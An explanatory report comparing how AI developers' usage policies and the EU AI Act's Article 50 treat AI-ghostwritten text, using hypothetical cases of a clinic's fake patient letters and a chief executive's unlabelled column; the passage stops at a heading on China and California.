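# How AI usage policies treat ghostwriting that deceives readers

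## What usage policies are, and how a ghostwritten text can mislead its reader

A usage policy is the set of rules an AI developer publishes on what customers may do with its models. Many developers call it an acceptable use policy, and a customer who breaks it can lose access to the service. These policies cover, among many other things, text that a model writes and a person then publishes.

Most such text is ghostwriting in the old sense, in which one party writes it and another agrees to put their name to it. Ministers and chief executives relied on human ghostwriters long before language models existed, and people now commonly use chatbots to draft letters and speeches. The reader, a third party who took no part in the exchange between customer and model, sees a name at the foot of the page and may draw false conclusions from it. Developers forbid certain uses that exploit this. The limits,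 and whether developers require disclosure (telling the reader that AI wrote the text or helped to write it), vary by company and by setting. The settings include an article under one's own name, a student essay, a customer review, large numbers of letters to a regulator, and a message in a stranger's name.

### The layers of rules

Four kinds of document bear on a ghostwritten text, and they do not all bind the same party.

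OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) are the contract between the individual user and the company. Users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK have separate terms. Business terms cover firms and programmers, including those who use the models through an API, the interface by which other software sends requests to a model. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) add rules for individual products and prevail if they conflict with the user's main agreement.

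A usage policy takes its legal force from the contract between the developer and the user. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) include the usage policy, and under Mistral AI's *Terms of Service for consumers outside of the European Union*, a customer who clicks "I agree" accepts both the terms and the policy. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) describes such policies as legally binding and as a way for developers to shift responsibility for risky uses onto users. A user who breaches the policy usually loses their account. The reader of a deceptive letter is not a party to the contract and would normally have to seek redress under fraud or consumer protection law.

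A usage policy can cover more than a company's direct customers. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also applies to people who use its model Claude through a cloud provider, and to the end users of other companies' products that include Claude. For example, it covers someone who buys a marketing app built on Claude, even if they have no account with Anthropic.

A model specification governs the model rather than the customer, so if the model departs from it, the developer has something to fix. Klyman calls such documents "model behavior policies" and describes two ways to impose them: training on human feedback, which makes the model more likely to refuse certain requests, and a filter that checks outputs as the model produces them. The specification and the usage policy need not match. Developers train their models to be polite without forbidding customers to write rude letters, and Anthropic tells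 users that being blocked does not by itself mean they have broken the policy. A model may also produce a letter whose later use breaks the policy, because the request may not reveal that use.

Some developers release models under open-weight licences, which let anyone download a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and run it on their own machines. The developer then has no account to suspend and few ways of knowing how people use the model. Klyman adds that these licences rest on copyright, and that it is unclear whether copyright protects a trained model at all. He still expects companies to comply, because their lawyers dislike the risk. Meta's licences for its Llama models go further, at least in their wording, and require users to cover third-party claims against Meta that arise from their use of the model.

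Sometimes no restriction applies. Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* (2025) excludes the company's open-source models and any product that runs on a customer's own infrastructure. Klyman's 2024 list of models without use restrictions includes Mistral's Mixtral-8x7B and xAI's Grok-1, both under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence. Someone who forges a testimonial with a downloaded copy of Mixtral does not break Mistral's usage policy, though they may well break the law.

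### Six policies and their dates

Developers revise these texts often, so a quotation is of little use without a date. Besides Anthropic and Mistral, the developers are OpenAI (*Usage policies*, 2026), Google (*Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy*, 2024), Grok's maker xAI (whose rules now appear as SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy*, 2026), and Meta (*Acceptable Use Policy* for Llama).

| Developer | Date of the text | Who must follow it | What a breach can cost |
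|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Effective 20 November 2026 | Anyone using OpenAI's services | Loss of access or other penalties, with a right to appeal |
| Anthropic | Effective 12 November 2026 | Anyone who submits inputs, directly or through another product | Warning, throttling, limits, suspension or termination |
| Google | Last modified 17 December 2024 | Users of generative AI in Google products that refer to the policy | The policy itself lists no penalty |
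| SpaceXSI (xAI) | Effective 14 August 2026 | Consumers, developers and businesses | Action against the account, up to termination |
| Mistral AI | Effective 28 November 2025, with a revision in June 2026 | Users of products on Mistral's own platform | Suspension or termination, and a report to the authorities where appropriate |
| Meta | Tied to the Llama licences | Llama licensees | Hard to enforce once the weights are on a user's machine |

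The 12 November date for Anthropic comes from Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* (2026), which quotes the company's own statement of it. According to Search Engine Journal's *Claude's New Rules Target Fake Sources Built To Sway AI Answers*, Anthropic released the text on 8 October 2026 to replace a version in force since 15 September 2025. The revision matters for ghostwriting because it gathers rules on fake accounts and fake news sites that were scattered across sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. They now sit under one heading that covers deceptive activity "whether political or commercial", so it applies to a business that promotes itself deceptively as well as to a propaganda outfit.

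*We're updating our Usage Policies* (OpenAI, 2026) lists changes on training rival models, on minors, on high-stakes and national security uses, and on companies that resell access to OpenAI's models, but none on deceit.

ConductAtlas (2026), a service that archives companies' terms, records three minor changes in the version of Mistral's usage policy effective 11 June 2026. Mistral renamed its chatbot from Le Chat to Vibe, moved reports of violations to a dedicated form, and loosened its wording on how quickly it investigates them. A copy that ConductAtlas captured in September still had the June date, so according to its records the prohibitions of November 2025 remain in force.

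Meta's newer models, named Muse, are harder to match to a policy. Meta lists them on its developer site next to a general Terms of Service. Vercel, which resells access to one of them, says on its page *Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor* that use is "subject to Meta's Terms & Privacy Policies" and names no other terms. The hosted Muse models therefore appear to fall under Meta's general terms. Muse Glimmer, which people can download, would need a licence, though not necessarily Llama's. Conclusions drawn from the Llama policy should not be extended to Muse.

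### What two earlier comparisons counted

Researchers have compared such rules before, on a larger scale and for other purposes. Klyman, a researcher at Stanford and Harvard, took an existing list of model developers and looked for use restrictions in each developer's terms of service, then in the licence of its best-known model, then in any separate document that either made binding. He found 30 policies as of April 2024. Nineteen of the developers were headquartered in the United States, and 12 of the 30 released their models' weights.

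He first read the policies line by line and listed every distinct prohibited use as a category. On a second reading, he counted a category as present in a policy only if the wording was nearly identical. The resulting grid showed which of the 127 categories each policy contained. Misinformation and disinformation, which he counted together, appeared in 26 policies, as did harassment and abuse. Plagiarism appeared in four. Anthropic's policy contained 69 of the prohibited uses, OpenAI's 46, Meta's 44 and Mistral's 38.

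A policy gets a higher total when it names prohibited practices explicitly, so the totals reflect how finely a company has divided a ban as well as how strict the ban is. OpenAI's current prohibition on "deceit", for example, is a single word that could cover a dozen practices Anthropic lists separately. Klyman himself makes a similar reservation. All 30 policies prohibit content that violates the law, and that general ban covers a good deal that no list mentions.

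He also measured how far pairs of policies agree, as the share of the 127 categories in which both have a one or both have a zero. Anthropic's policy scored below 0.6 against Meta's and against Mistral's, which is low, since two empty policies would score 1. The short policies of small companies were very similar, probably mostly because they omit the same categories.

In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) studied a smaller, later sample, the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI from November 2025. They copied out Anthropic's clauses first because these were the most comprehensive, then checked the other four companies' terms against them and added any clauses Anthropic lacked. They grouped the clauses under 15 headings. Anthropic has rules under all 15, OpenAI 13, Google 10, DeepSeek 8 and xAI 7.

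That ranking partly reflects the method, because the headings came from Anthropic's and OpenAI's own documents, which made those two companies likely to fill the grid. The paper's prose is more useful on ghostwriting than the grid, since there the researchers single out Google for banning claims that a human made generated content. They found specific rules on misinformation only at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and they also credit Google with a ban on creating fake personas. Google's policy, unchanged since December 2024, has a clause on impersonating "an individual (living or dead)" but does not mention personas, so the researchers may have been using another of Google's many documents or have confused two companies' clauses. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all issued new policy texts since.

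Both studies sort rules by subject, such as fraud, privacy and elections. These categories fit ghostwriting poorly because a ghostwritten letter can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. Whether it misleads depends on what the reader comes to believe about where it came from.

### Three things a reader can get wrong

When a local newspaper prints a letter praising a clinic, a reader may believe that a human wrote it, that the named author holds this opinion and received the treatment it describes, and that the letter is independent. Independent here means that nobody paid for the letter and that the same person or group isn't behind other letters like it. Any one of these three beliefs can be false while the other two are true.

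Suppose the writer is a patient who had a knee operation at the clinic. She types a few details into a chatbot: the date, the surgeon's name, the nurse who rang her at home, how she walks now. The model returns four paragraphs, and she corrects one and signs the letter. A reader who assumes she chose the words herself is mistaken, but is right that she had the operation, that she is grateful, and that nobody put her up to it. How much the mistake matters depends on what the reader wanted from the letter. It matters very little to someone choosing a surgeon, but it would defeat the purpose for a teacher marking the same paragraphs as a writing exercise.

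Small changes to the story could make her letter misleading in ways readers couldn't detect from the text. The model might add that her pain went away within a week, and she might leave that in even though it took two months, so that she signs her name to an experience she didn't have. Or the clinic might have reduced her bill in return for the letter, in which case the letter isn't independent, regardless of who wrote it.

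If the clinic's owner asks the chatbot for the same letter in the voice of a patient and signs it with a made-up name, all three beliefs are false, even if the wording is identical. The reader would be no better off if the owner had typed every word himself. A "Written with AI" label at the foot of the page would correct the belief about composition, but the reader would still trust a patient who does not exist. Disclosing the owner's name would be more useful.

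The developers are close to agreement on the owner's letter, though their wording differs. Anthropic names fake reviews among its examples of prohibited deception. SpaceXSI lists falsified "endorsements", and Mistral AI bans content "intended to deceive others". OpenAI and Google rely on general bans on deceit and on deceptive actions. The developers differ more on the patient's letter, because it misleads its reader only about how it was written. Some have an authorship clause, a rule against presenting AI output as human writing, but its wording varies and others have no such clause.

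In the last version the owner asks for 200 letters, each with a different invented name, ailment and tone. Each letter deceives in the same way the first one did, and together they also mislead readers about how many people are satisfied with the clinic. Anthropic's policy forbids fake personas that mislead people about "how widely a view is held", and gives astroturfing, or faking spontaneous public support, as an example.

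Simple arithmetic shows why it matters so much that letters are independent. Suppose a reader starts with even odds that the clinic is good, and thinks a good clinic is twice as likely as a bad one to receive an unprompted letter of praise. One letter moves the odds to 2 to 1, and ten independent letters move them to 1,024 to 1. But an owner who writes all ten would have written them whatever the clinic was like, so they are no evidence and the odds should stay even. Readers take a large number of letters as a sign of agreement, even though they don't calculate odds this way and the figures become absurd with 200 letters. A model makes it easy to produce that many, whereas an owner working alone would probably tire or start to repeat himself well before the two-hundredth.

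Similar wording, however, does not prove that letters have a common author. If 200 real patients each asked a chatbot for help, their letters might share phrases and even a structure, but each would still be a separate patient's account. If the clinic sent 200 real patients a finished draft to sign, the patients and their operations would be real, and the reader would be wrong mainly in thinking that each patient had independently decided to write.

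## Publishing AI-written text under one's own name

Suppose the chief executive of an engineering firm wants to publish a column on apprenticeships in a trade newspaper. He gives a chatbot his opinions and a few figures, changes two sentences in the 800-word draft it produces, and sends the text to the editor. The column appears under his name with no mention of AI. When a reader later emails to ask whether he used a chatbot, he replies that he wrote every word himself.

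Readers of the column were mistaken only about who wrote it. He holds the opinions in it, and nobody paid him to express them. The email is more serious because he used it to lie to someone who had asked him a direct question.

Usage policies mostly govern what a customer does with a model. An authorship clause is unusual because it also governs what the customer later says about the text, even in an email typed without a model. OpenAI, Google and Meta have such a clause, and SpaceXSI has something close to one. Mistral has none, and Anthropic removed its own in the policy that takes effect on 12 November 2026.

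### The clauses compared

OpenAI has the plainest clause, under which an individual user may not "Represent that Output was human-generated when it was not". The clause has no intent condition, such as "in order to deceive", so even a careless falsehood breaches it. The email is a clear breach. The column probably isn't, because by custom a byline identifies whose column it is, not necessarily who composed it. However, OpenAI does not define "represent", and in law people can make a representation through their conduct, so someone could argue that signing a first-person column counts. OpenAI weakens this argument in its sharing policy, where it tells people who publish AI-assisted text to attribute it to themselves.

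The rules also depend on which account he used. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* and its *Education Terms*, which cover teachers, contain the same ban. The restrictions in the May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement with businesses and programmers include no authorship clause, but the agreement binds customers to the usage policies, which ban "deceit" without mentioning human authorship. If he drafted the column in his firm's ChatGPT Enterprise workspace, OpenAI would have to treat the email as deceit to find a violation. Even then, it is debatable whether he used the service to deceive anyone or only lied about it later.

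Google's clause is narrower. It forbids misrepresenting where generated content came from by "claiming it was created solely by a human, in order to deceive". If the chief executive says "I wrote every word", he makes such a claim, and he makes it to deceive the reader. "I wrote it" is less clear, since someone who supplied the ideas and edited the draft could say that without claiming to have worked alone. If he says nothing, he makes no claim. Elsewhere in the same list, Google forbids impersonating an individual "without explicit disclosure", but it attaches no such condition to the rule on provenance. Google could still act against the byline alone under its general ban on "other deceptive actions", but only if it considered the byline deceptive. It also reserves the right to make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons. A newspaper that printed a human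 column beside a generated one and asked readers to guess which was which might qualify.

Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) forbids "Representing that the use of Llama 4 or outputs are human-generated". This clause falls under a heading that forbids using the model to "Intentionally deceive or mislead others", so it covers only intentional deception. That makes it close to Google's rule without the word "solely". Licensees also promise not to "allow others to use" the model in the listed ways. If the firm's communications department drafts the column with Llama on its own server, the firm could be in breach because of what its chief executive tells a reader.

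Only SpaceXSI (2026) has wording that could directly forbid leaving AI use undisclosed. Its policy bans "Misleading others or not being transparent regarding your use of AI". The email falls under the first half because it misleads a reader about the writer's use of AI. The second half, read literally, covers a column with no note about AI. But the clause is one of several examples of "Not complying with laws or regulations", which suggests that SpaceXSI meant a lack of transparency that the law already forbids. The clause's own examples are phishing, fake accounts, and services that hide or invent a connection with SpaceXSI, none of which resembles a signed newspaper column. These examples are not exhaustive, though, so a cautious user of Grok would add a note.

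The only relevant rule in Mistral's policy is its general ban on content intended to deceive others. The ban does not cover the column, which is sincere, or the email, which is deceptive but was written by a person. If the chief executive had asked Mistral's chatbot to draft the denial, he would have broken the rule, because the output would have been meant to deceive.

The same is largely true at Anthropic, whose new text forbids using its products to spread misleading information about a person. Its rules on origin and attribution target fake personas, fake accounts and the impersonation of real people. A chief executive who signs his own name to opinions he holds does none of these things. He could still breach a clause against submitting "AI-assisted work without proper permission or attribution". The corresponding rule in earlier versions was about plagiarism and academic dishonesty.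 The new wording also applies outside universities, and "proper" presumably refers to the rules of whoever receives the work. If the newspaper requires contributors to declare AI use, submitting the column without a declaration would probably be a breach. Anthropic also forbids customers to get round the terms of other platforms, so posting the column unlabelled on a website that requires AI labels would probably be a breach too.

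| Developer | Signed column with no note | "I wrote every word" |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, individual account | Probably allowed by the authorship clause, but the sharing policy may require a note | Forbidden |
| OpenAI, business account | The sharing policy may require a note | No authorship clause; possibly "deceit" |
| Google | Allowed unless Google treats it as a deceptive action | Forbidden if he means to deceive |
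| Meta (Llama 4) | Probably allowed | Forbidden if he means to deceive |
| SpaceXSI | Forbidden on a literal reading, doubtful in context | Forbidden |
| Mistral AI | Allowed | Forbidden if the model drafts the denial |
| Anthropic | Allowed unless the publisher requires a note | Forbidden if the model drafts the denial |

Smaller companies have adopted similar clauses. Writer, which sells AI writing tools to businesses, forbids customers in its *Acceptable use policy* to "misrepresent that an output of the Services is human-generated". This probably refers to outright denials rather than missing labels. Businesses presumably buy such tools to produce text to publish as their own, so treating a missing label as misrepresentation would forbid much of the product's ordinary use.

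### Between silence and a false claim

Many cases fall between simply putting one's name on AI-written text and claiming "I wrote every word", and the policy clauses draw the line between allowed and prohibited use at different points.

The model may put a claim of authorship into the column. If asked for a personal tone, it might open with the chief executive sitting down to write on a Sunday evening. If he leaves that sentence in, he has published a false statement about how the column was written, and OpenAI's clause plausibly covers it. Google's probably does not, because saying that he sat down to write does not quite deny that he had help.

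He might also make the claim to the editor rather than to readers, for example by ticking a box marked "This is my own unaided work" on the newspaper's contributor form. None of the clauses specifies an audience, so a false assurance to the editor counts as much as one to the public.

Evasive answers are harder to classify. "Those are my views, and I stand by them" is true but leaves the reader no better informed. It misrepresents nothing, so only SpaceXSI's wording on transparency could cover it. "My team helped me with it" is worse when the team was a chatbot. The chief executive knows the reader will picture people, and so has represented the output as human-generated without using those words.

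The OpenAI and Google policies also differ on texts that mix human and AI writing. OpenAI defines output as what a user receives from the service in response to an input. If the chief executive wrote the column himself and pasted it in for a spelling check, the corrected version would be output. He could still call it human-generated, because OpenAI's rule covers that claim only "when it was not" true. If he rewrote a generated draft until hardly a phrase survived, it is unclear whether his column contains any output. Google's word "solely" handles mixed texts more neatly. A person who wrote with the model can say "I wrote this", but "no AI was involved" is a false claim even if the model contributed only one paragraph.

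### How the wording changed

OpenAI began by regulating particular kinds of writing tool. According to the changelog under its usage policies, in February 2021 it "Clarified the impermissibility of Tweet and Instagram generators", and in January 2022 it simplified its guidelines for copywriting and for writing and editing articles. At that time, developers had to submit their applications for approval. Later in 2022, OpenAI replaced this requirement with general rules on conduct.

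By March 2023, OpenAI's terms forbade users to represent output as human-generated "or otherwise violate our Usage Policies" (OpenAI, 2023). The word "otherwise" implies that the company regarded a false claim of authorship as one kind of policy violation. The same list of restrictions mentioned API keys, so it evidently applied to programmers as well as to people chatting with the model. By December 2024, the authorship clause was a separate item in the terms for individuals, with its current wording (OpenAI, 2024). The business agreement of May 2025 does not include it. Between 2023 and 2025, a rule that had covered everyone came to cover mainly individual users, although companies publish far more text than most individuals do.

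Google's policy has also become narrower. The 2023 version covered both falsely claiming that a human created the output and passing it off as original work. The second provision came closer to covering silent ghostwriting, because readers may well assume that an unlabelled column is its author's original work even if he never mentions AI. The December 2024 version keeps only the provision on false claims of human creation.

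Anthropic's wording has changed most. Its policy of 15 September 2023 forbade customers to "Impersonate a human by presenting results as human-generated". The same sentence also banned using results in a way "intended to convince a natural person that they are communicating with a natural person". Anthropic listed both under deceptive or misleading content. The first ban is hard to apply to the chief executive because "impersonate" fits a program that poses as a person better than a person who signs a program's draft. Still, "presenting results as human-generated" describes what he did at least as well as it describes what a bot does.

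In June 2024 Anthropic moved the sentence to a section on privacy and identity and added "when they are not" at the end. That version also banned advocacy of any political "issue or position", so a column pressing ministers to fund more apprenticeships might have broken the rule with or without a note about AI.

Anthropic lifted that blanket ban in September 2025. Its *Usage Policy Update* explains that users had found the ban an obstacle to policy research, civic education and political writing. The revised policy kept the authorship wording, which ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Privacy and Identity Rights Violations* (2026) quotes in full from a copy captured on 6 March 2026, almost six months after the revision took effect.

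Anthropic does not appear to have explained why it then dropped the phrase "presenting results as human-generated". The most likely reason is that the phrase was too broad. People use Claude to write emails, speeches and reports that they send as their own, and a literal reading could have prohibited most of them. The November 2026 text concentrates on invented identities and on bots that claim to be human. It still restricts some undisclosed AI writing that is sent at scale or aimed at automated readers. Customers may not send voters or officials automated messages at scale "that conceal their artificial origin", and they may not place content that misrepresents its "authorship" in sources that search engines and AI systems rely on.

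A second rule disappeared with less notice. In 2024, Anthropic classed systems that "automatically generate content and publish it for external consumption" as high-risk when they produced media or professional journalism, and businesses that ran them had to tell their customers or end users that they relied on Claude. The rule would have covered a news site that published generated articles automatically, but not the chief executive, who read his column and sent it in himself. The high-risk list of November 2026 has no entry for media.

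### OpenAI's sharing and publication policy

OpenAI also has a *Sharing & publication policy*, which goes well beyond a ban on false claims. It lets people post a model's output on social media, show it on a livestream or demonstrate it to an audience, on several conditions. They must review each item by hand before sharing it, attribute it to themselves or their company, and indicate that it is AI-generated "in a way no user could reasonably miss or misunderstand".

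Under OpenAI's policy, anyone who publishes a book, story or other written work "created in part with the OpenAI API" must put their own or their company's name on it and disclose AI's role in terms a typical reader would easily understand. They should explain in a foreword, introduction or similar section who did the drafting, editing and so on. They should not present the text as wholly human or wholly AI-generated, and a human must take ultimate responsibility for it. OpenAI offers a sample statement in which the author says that they generated the text in part with GPT-3, reviewed and revised it, and take responsibility for the result.

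This policy still formally binds users, even though it mentions GPT-3, a model from 2020. The terms for individuals, in force since January 2026, name the policy and require users to comply with it. The European terms make it part of the contract. The May 2025 business agreement also incorporates it, but every other part of that agreement takes precedence if they conflict. OpenAI's *Terms & policies*, the company's index of its rules, still lists it. A customer who ignores the policy where it applies is in breach of contract.

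It is less certain how far the page applies, because OpenAI wrote it for a different product. It tells users that they are "interacting with the raw model", which is not true of ChatGPT, and it refers to a Content Policy that OpenAI merged into its usage policies in February 2023. OpenAI has edited the page at least once, removing political campaigns from the topics that authors had to avoid, but it left the reference to GPT-3 in place.

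Suppose the chief executive drafted his column in ChatGPT. If he posts it on LinkedIn, the rules on social media apply fairly directly and he needs a prominent note. If it appears in the trade newspaper, the relevant part of the policy refers to work made with the API, which he did not use, so he could argue that it doesn't cover his column. OpenAI could answer that its European terms describe the policy as setting rules for sharing "Content", which includes ChatGPT's output. Both readings are reasonable, but the broader one would put a very large number of ordinary posts and articles in breach, which is a reason to doubt that OpenAI enforces it.

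OpenAI's disclosure requirement is clearer for synthetic speech. Its service terms of 13 November 2026 require businesses that use Prompt-to-Voice, a tool that creates voices from written descriptions, to "clearly disclose that generated speech is AI-generated". They must also leave OpenAI's markers of AI origin intact and pass the same duties on to their users. If the engineering firm used the tool to publish the column as audio, the rule would require it to tell listeners that the voice was synthetic, but not that a model had written the words.

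### Talking to a chatbot and reading a drafted text

People often confuse the duty to label AI-drafted text with the duty to tell someone that they are talking to a machine. Several policies encourage this by putting both duties in one sentence. Anthropic did so in 2023 and 2024. Meta's clause covers both "the use of Llama 4" and its "outputs", and the wording goes back at least to Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy*. Writer also combines the duties but reverses the second, forbidding its customers to misrepresent to people "that they are interacting with an AI system rather than a human". Taken literally, this stops a human from pretending to be a chatbot, when Writer surely meant the reverse.

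When Anthropic removed its general ban on presenting output as human-generated, it kept its disclosure rule for chatbots and made it more specific. In 2023, businesses had to disclose the AI if their external customers dealt with it directly. The November 2026 text requires every consumer-facing chatbot, and every AI agent that communicates directly with external users, to disclose that it is not human. The notice must appear at least at the start of each session or in the product's interface, and it need not name Claude. This duty applies whether or not anyone asks.

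The difference in treatment makes sense. A person who chats with a machine receives replies that nobody has read, but may assume someone is there and so confide in it or argue to change its mind. The reader of a signed column cannot make that mistake, because a particular person chose to publish the text and the reader can write to them.

An AI-written email can be ghostwriting or a message from a machine, depending on whether the person named as sender reviews it. If a chief executive asks Claude to draft a reply, checks it and sends it, he has used a ghostwriter. If an agent answers all his correspondence in his name without his seeing it, each correspondent is dealing with a machine, and Anthropic's rule requires it to identify itself. Some arrangements are hard to classify, such as an agent that sends each draft after ten minutes unless he intervenes, because he could stop any message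 but most days won't look. OpenAI's service terms make users responsible for whatever its agents share on their behalf, but that provision doesn't settle what the recipient should know.

Anthropic's rules for high-risk uses also require that a person who receives an AI-generated recommendation about their own legal position, health or investments, among other matters, be "clearly told that AI was used to produce it". A qualified person must review the recommendation first and remains responsible for it. Suppose the chief executive ran an investment firm instead. He could publish a general column on how bonds work without disclosing the use of AI, because general information is exempt. If Claude worked out that a particular client should sell her bonds, the firm would have to tell her that AI was used, even if an adviser had checked and signed the letter. If the adviser reached that conclusion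 herself and used Claude only to word the letter, the duty probably would not arise, because the rule depends much more on where the recommendation came from than on who wrote the sentences.

### Whether it is enough to adopt the text

The main argument for allowing undisclosed ghostwriting is that the named author adopts the text. Readers of a chief executive's column mostly want to know what he thinks and what his firm may do. They also want someone to hold to account if the figures are wrong. He can give them this without writing a sentence, as long as he has read the column, agrees with it and will answer for it. Readers already know that executives have speechwriters, so the byline misleads few of them. On this view, requiring a label for a chatbot would be odd when nobody requires one for a press officer who did the same work.

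Labeling a text "written with AI" can also mislead readers by suggesting that nobody takes responsibility for it, even when the chief executive supplied the argument and checked the numbers. Readers learn little from the label, because AI may have corrected a comma or written the whole draft. The law still requires a label in some settings.

Someone who signs a column he has not read cannot be said to agree with it, so he has not really adopted it as his own. The developers' rules partly reflect this. OpenAI makes users responsible for their content and requires them to evaluate output before sharing it, with human review where appropriate. A chief executive who published the draft unread could breach that duty even if he told readers that AI wrote it. OpenAI's sharing policy requires the human both to take responsibility for the text and to disclose AI's role, so adoption is necessary but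 not sufficient. Anthropic's current policy comes closer to treating adoption as sufficient, at least for a column.

Critics reply that readers also infer effort and skill from authorship, not just opinion and accountability. A letter of condolence comforts people partly because somebody struggled to find the words. An employer reads a cover letter for evidence that the applicant can write one. In both cases, even if the signer means every sentence, the reader may still draw a false conclusion about the effort or skill behind the letter.

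Suppose 80% of strong applicants and 20% of weak ones can write an excellent cover letter unaided. An excellent letter then multiplies the odds that an applicant is strong by four. If chatbots enable 90% of both groups to send one, the letter no longer changes those odds, so an employer can't infer from it that the applicant is strong. This happens even if nobody lies. Strong applicants who still write their own letters also lose out, because the employer can't tell which they are. Voluntary disclosure does little to help them, since applicants who used a chatbot do better by not saying so.

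Defenders can answer that human ghostwriting always had this effect and that readers adjusted to it. That argument is stronger for chief executives than for job applicants or bereaved neighbours, who until recently had no ghostwriters and gave readers no reason to suspect otherwise. The custom that makes undisclosed ghostwriting harmless applies only to some kinds of writing and some kinds of author, though it may spread as more people assume that everyone uses a chatbot. For now, undisclosed ghostwriting misleads more readers in a cover letter than in a column, a distinction that none of the authorship clauses makes.

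Both sides can agree that the chief executive was wrong to lie in the email exchange. By asking whether he used a chatbot, the reader showed that it mattered to her and that she was no longer relying on custom. Asking was also her only practical way to find out, and his lie took that away. The argument from adoption doesn't justify the lie, because he could have stood behind the column just as firmly after admitting that a machine drafted it. He could also have declined to discuss how he writes, which would have protected his privacy without giving her a false belief. Of the six developers, only SpaceXSI has wording that might forbid such a refusal.

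## When the law requires an AI label, and how readers respond to one

In the European Union, the law may require the chief executive to label his column even if his chatbot's developer does not. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has required a label on some AI-written text that informs the public. Text is exempt if a human has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Most careful ghostwriting for publication meets both conditions.

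### Which texts need a label

The rule, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, covers text "published with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest". The duty falls on the deployer, the Act's term for a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* excludes purely personal use but includes use at work and in any activity that regularly earns the person money. Someone who blogs about the town council as a hobby therefore does not have to label AI text. If the engineering firm's press office drafts the column with AI, the deployer is the firm, not its employees.

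The European Commission (2026) explained the rest of the test in guidelines of 20 July. A text is published if a fairly large and open-ended group of unrelated people can read it, even behind a paywall. It informs the public if it conveys knowledge, facts or opinions, so opinion columns can qualify as well as news reports. Matters of public interest include politics, public services, health, the environment, consumer safety and any economic development that people may want to debate, so a column on apprenticeships almost certainly qualifies.

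Private correspondence is not published, so Article 50(4) does nothing for someone who receives a ghostwritten cover letter or letter of condolence.

Where the rule applies, readers must be able to see the label by the time they first encounter the text, for example at its start. Neither a line in the website's terms of use nor a mark that only software can detect is enough.

### Human review and editorial responsibility

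The exemption has two conditions. First, the text must have gone through human review or editorial control. The Commission describes review as a deliberate examination of the substance by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement, which must at least include checking the facts. Editorial control means that someone such as an editor has the authority to approve, change or reject the text based on its substance, and uses that authority. Second, a person or organisation must hold ultimate legal responsibility for publication. The Commission adds that the public should be able to find out easily who that is and how to contact them.

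The Commission's examples include these:

| AI-written text | Label needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Storm warning that a weather institute posts without review | Yes | It concerns public safety and nobody checked it |
| Safety warning that a public official approved | No | The official reviewed it and the agency is responsible |
| Articles that a second AI edited and a human checked only for grammar | Yes | A grammar check is not a review of substance |
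| Self-published climate book that no competent person reviewed | Yes | Selling it as a book does not replace review |
| Fantasy novel | No | It does not inform the public on matters of public interest |
| Consultant's advice to one client | No | It is not published |

The exemption depends on whether someone examined the argument and checked the figures, so it does not matter that the chief executive changed only two sentences of his 800-word draft. He knows the subject well enough to do this review himself, and the newspaper's editor may review the column again. The newspaper's publisher would normally hold editorial responsibility, so the column can appear without a label. If he posted it on the firm's website, the firm could also use the exemption, as long as it took responsibility for the text and said whom to contact.

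This exemption is close to the idea that a named author may use a ghostwriter if he adopts the text, but a column can meet one condition without meeting the other. If an editor checks the draft thoroughly, the exemption could apply even though the named author has never read the opinions attributed to him. But if he reads the column, agrees with every word and posts it on the firm's site without checking any of the figures, the firm would have to label it.

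If the editor approves the column and a colleague then has a chatbot rewrite two paragraphs to fit the page, the exemption lapses, and someone would have to review the new version or label it. The Commission calls its guidelines a "first interpretation", and courts may read the exemption more narrowly.

None of this covers the private email in which he claimed to have written every word. Only the developers' authorship clauses deal with it directly.

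The exemption does not cover audio or video either. If the firm had an AI clone of the chief executive's voice read the column aloud, the recording would probably count as a deepfake, meaning AI-generated or altered media that resembles something real and could pass for authentic. The firm would then have to label the recording, even though it could print the same words without a label.

### Dates, penalties and the code of practice

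The Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act that EU legislators adopted in 2026, did not postpone the duty to label text. The only Article 50 transparency duty it gave extra time for is in Article 50(2), which requires providers of generative AI systems to mark the systems' output so that software can detect it. Providers have until 2 December 2026 to comply for systems that were on the market before 2 August. Text published before 2 August needs no label, but a draft generated in July and published in September does, unless it qualifies for the exemption.

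A company that breaches Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two, so the engineering firm could be fined at most €600,000 if its turnover were €20 million. National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may complain to them, so readers have a formal route that a developer's contract with its customer doesn't give them.

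The Commission also published a code of practice on marking and labelling on 10 June 2026. Digital Watch's *EU publishes the final Code for labelling AI-generated content* reports that the code guides providers on marking and detecting AI-generated text, images, audio and video, with separate guidance for deployers. Signing is voluntary, but the law firm Jones Day, in *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026), expects the code to become an important reference point for compliance. The Commission's guidelines also give companies reasons to sign. Authorities will check mainly whether signatories have kept to the code, and may count this in their favour when setting a fine. Companies that don't sign have to show how their own measures meet the law and should expect more requests for information. The code may be most useful to organisations outside the media, which can follow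 it to show that a human reviewed a text, while newspapers can point to their existing editorial procedures.

The exemption for reviewed text applies only to the visible label. A column that lawfully appears without a label may still carry the AI provider's hidden mark, if the mark survives editing. *When Transparency Changes Creativity*, from Rhine-Main Universities, reports that Anthropic has announced a watermark for AI-generated text. A reader with suitable software might therefore one day detect AI ghostwriting that nobody had to disclose.

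### China and California

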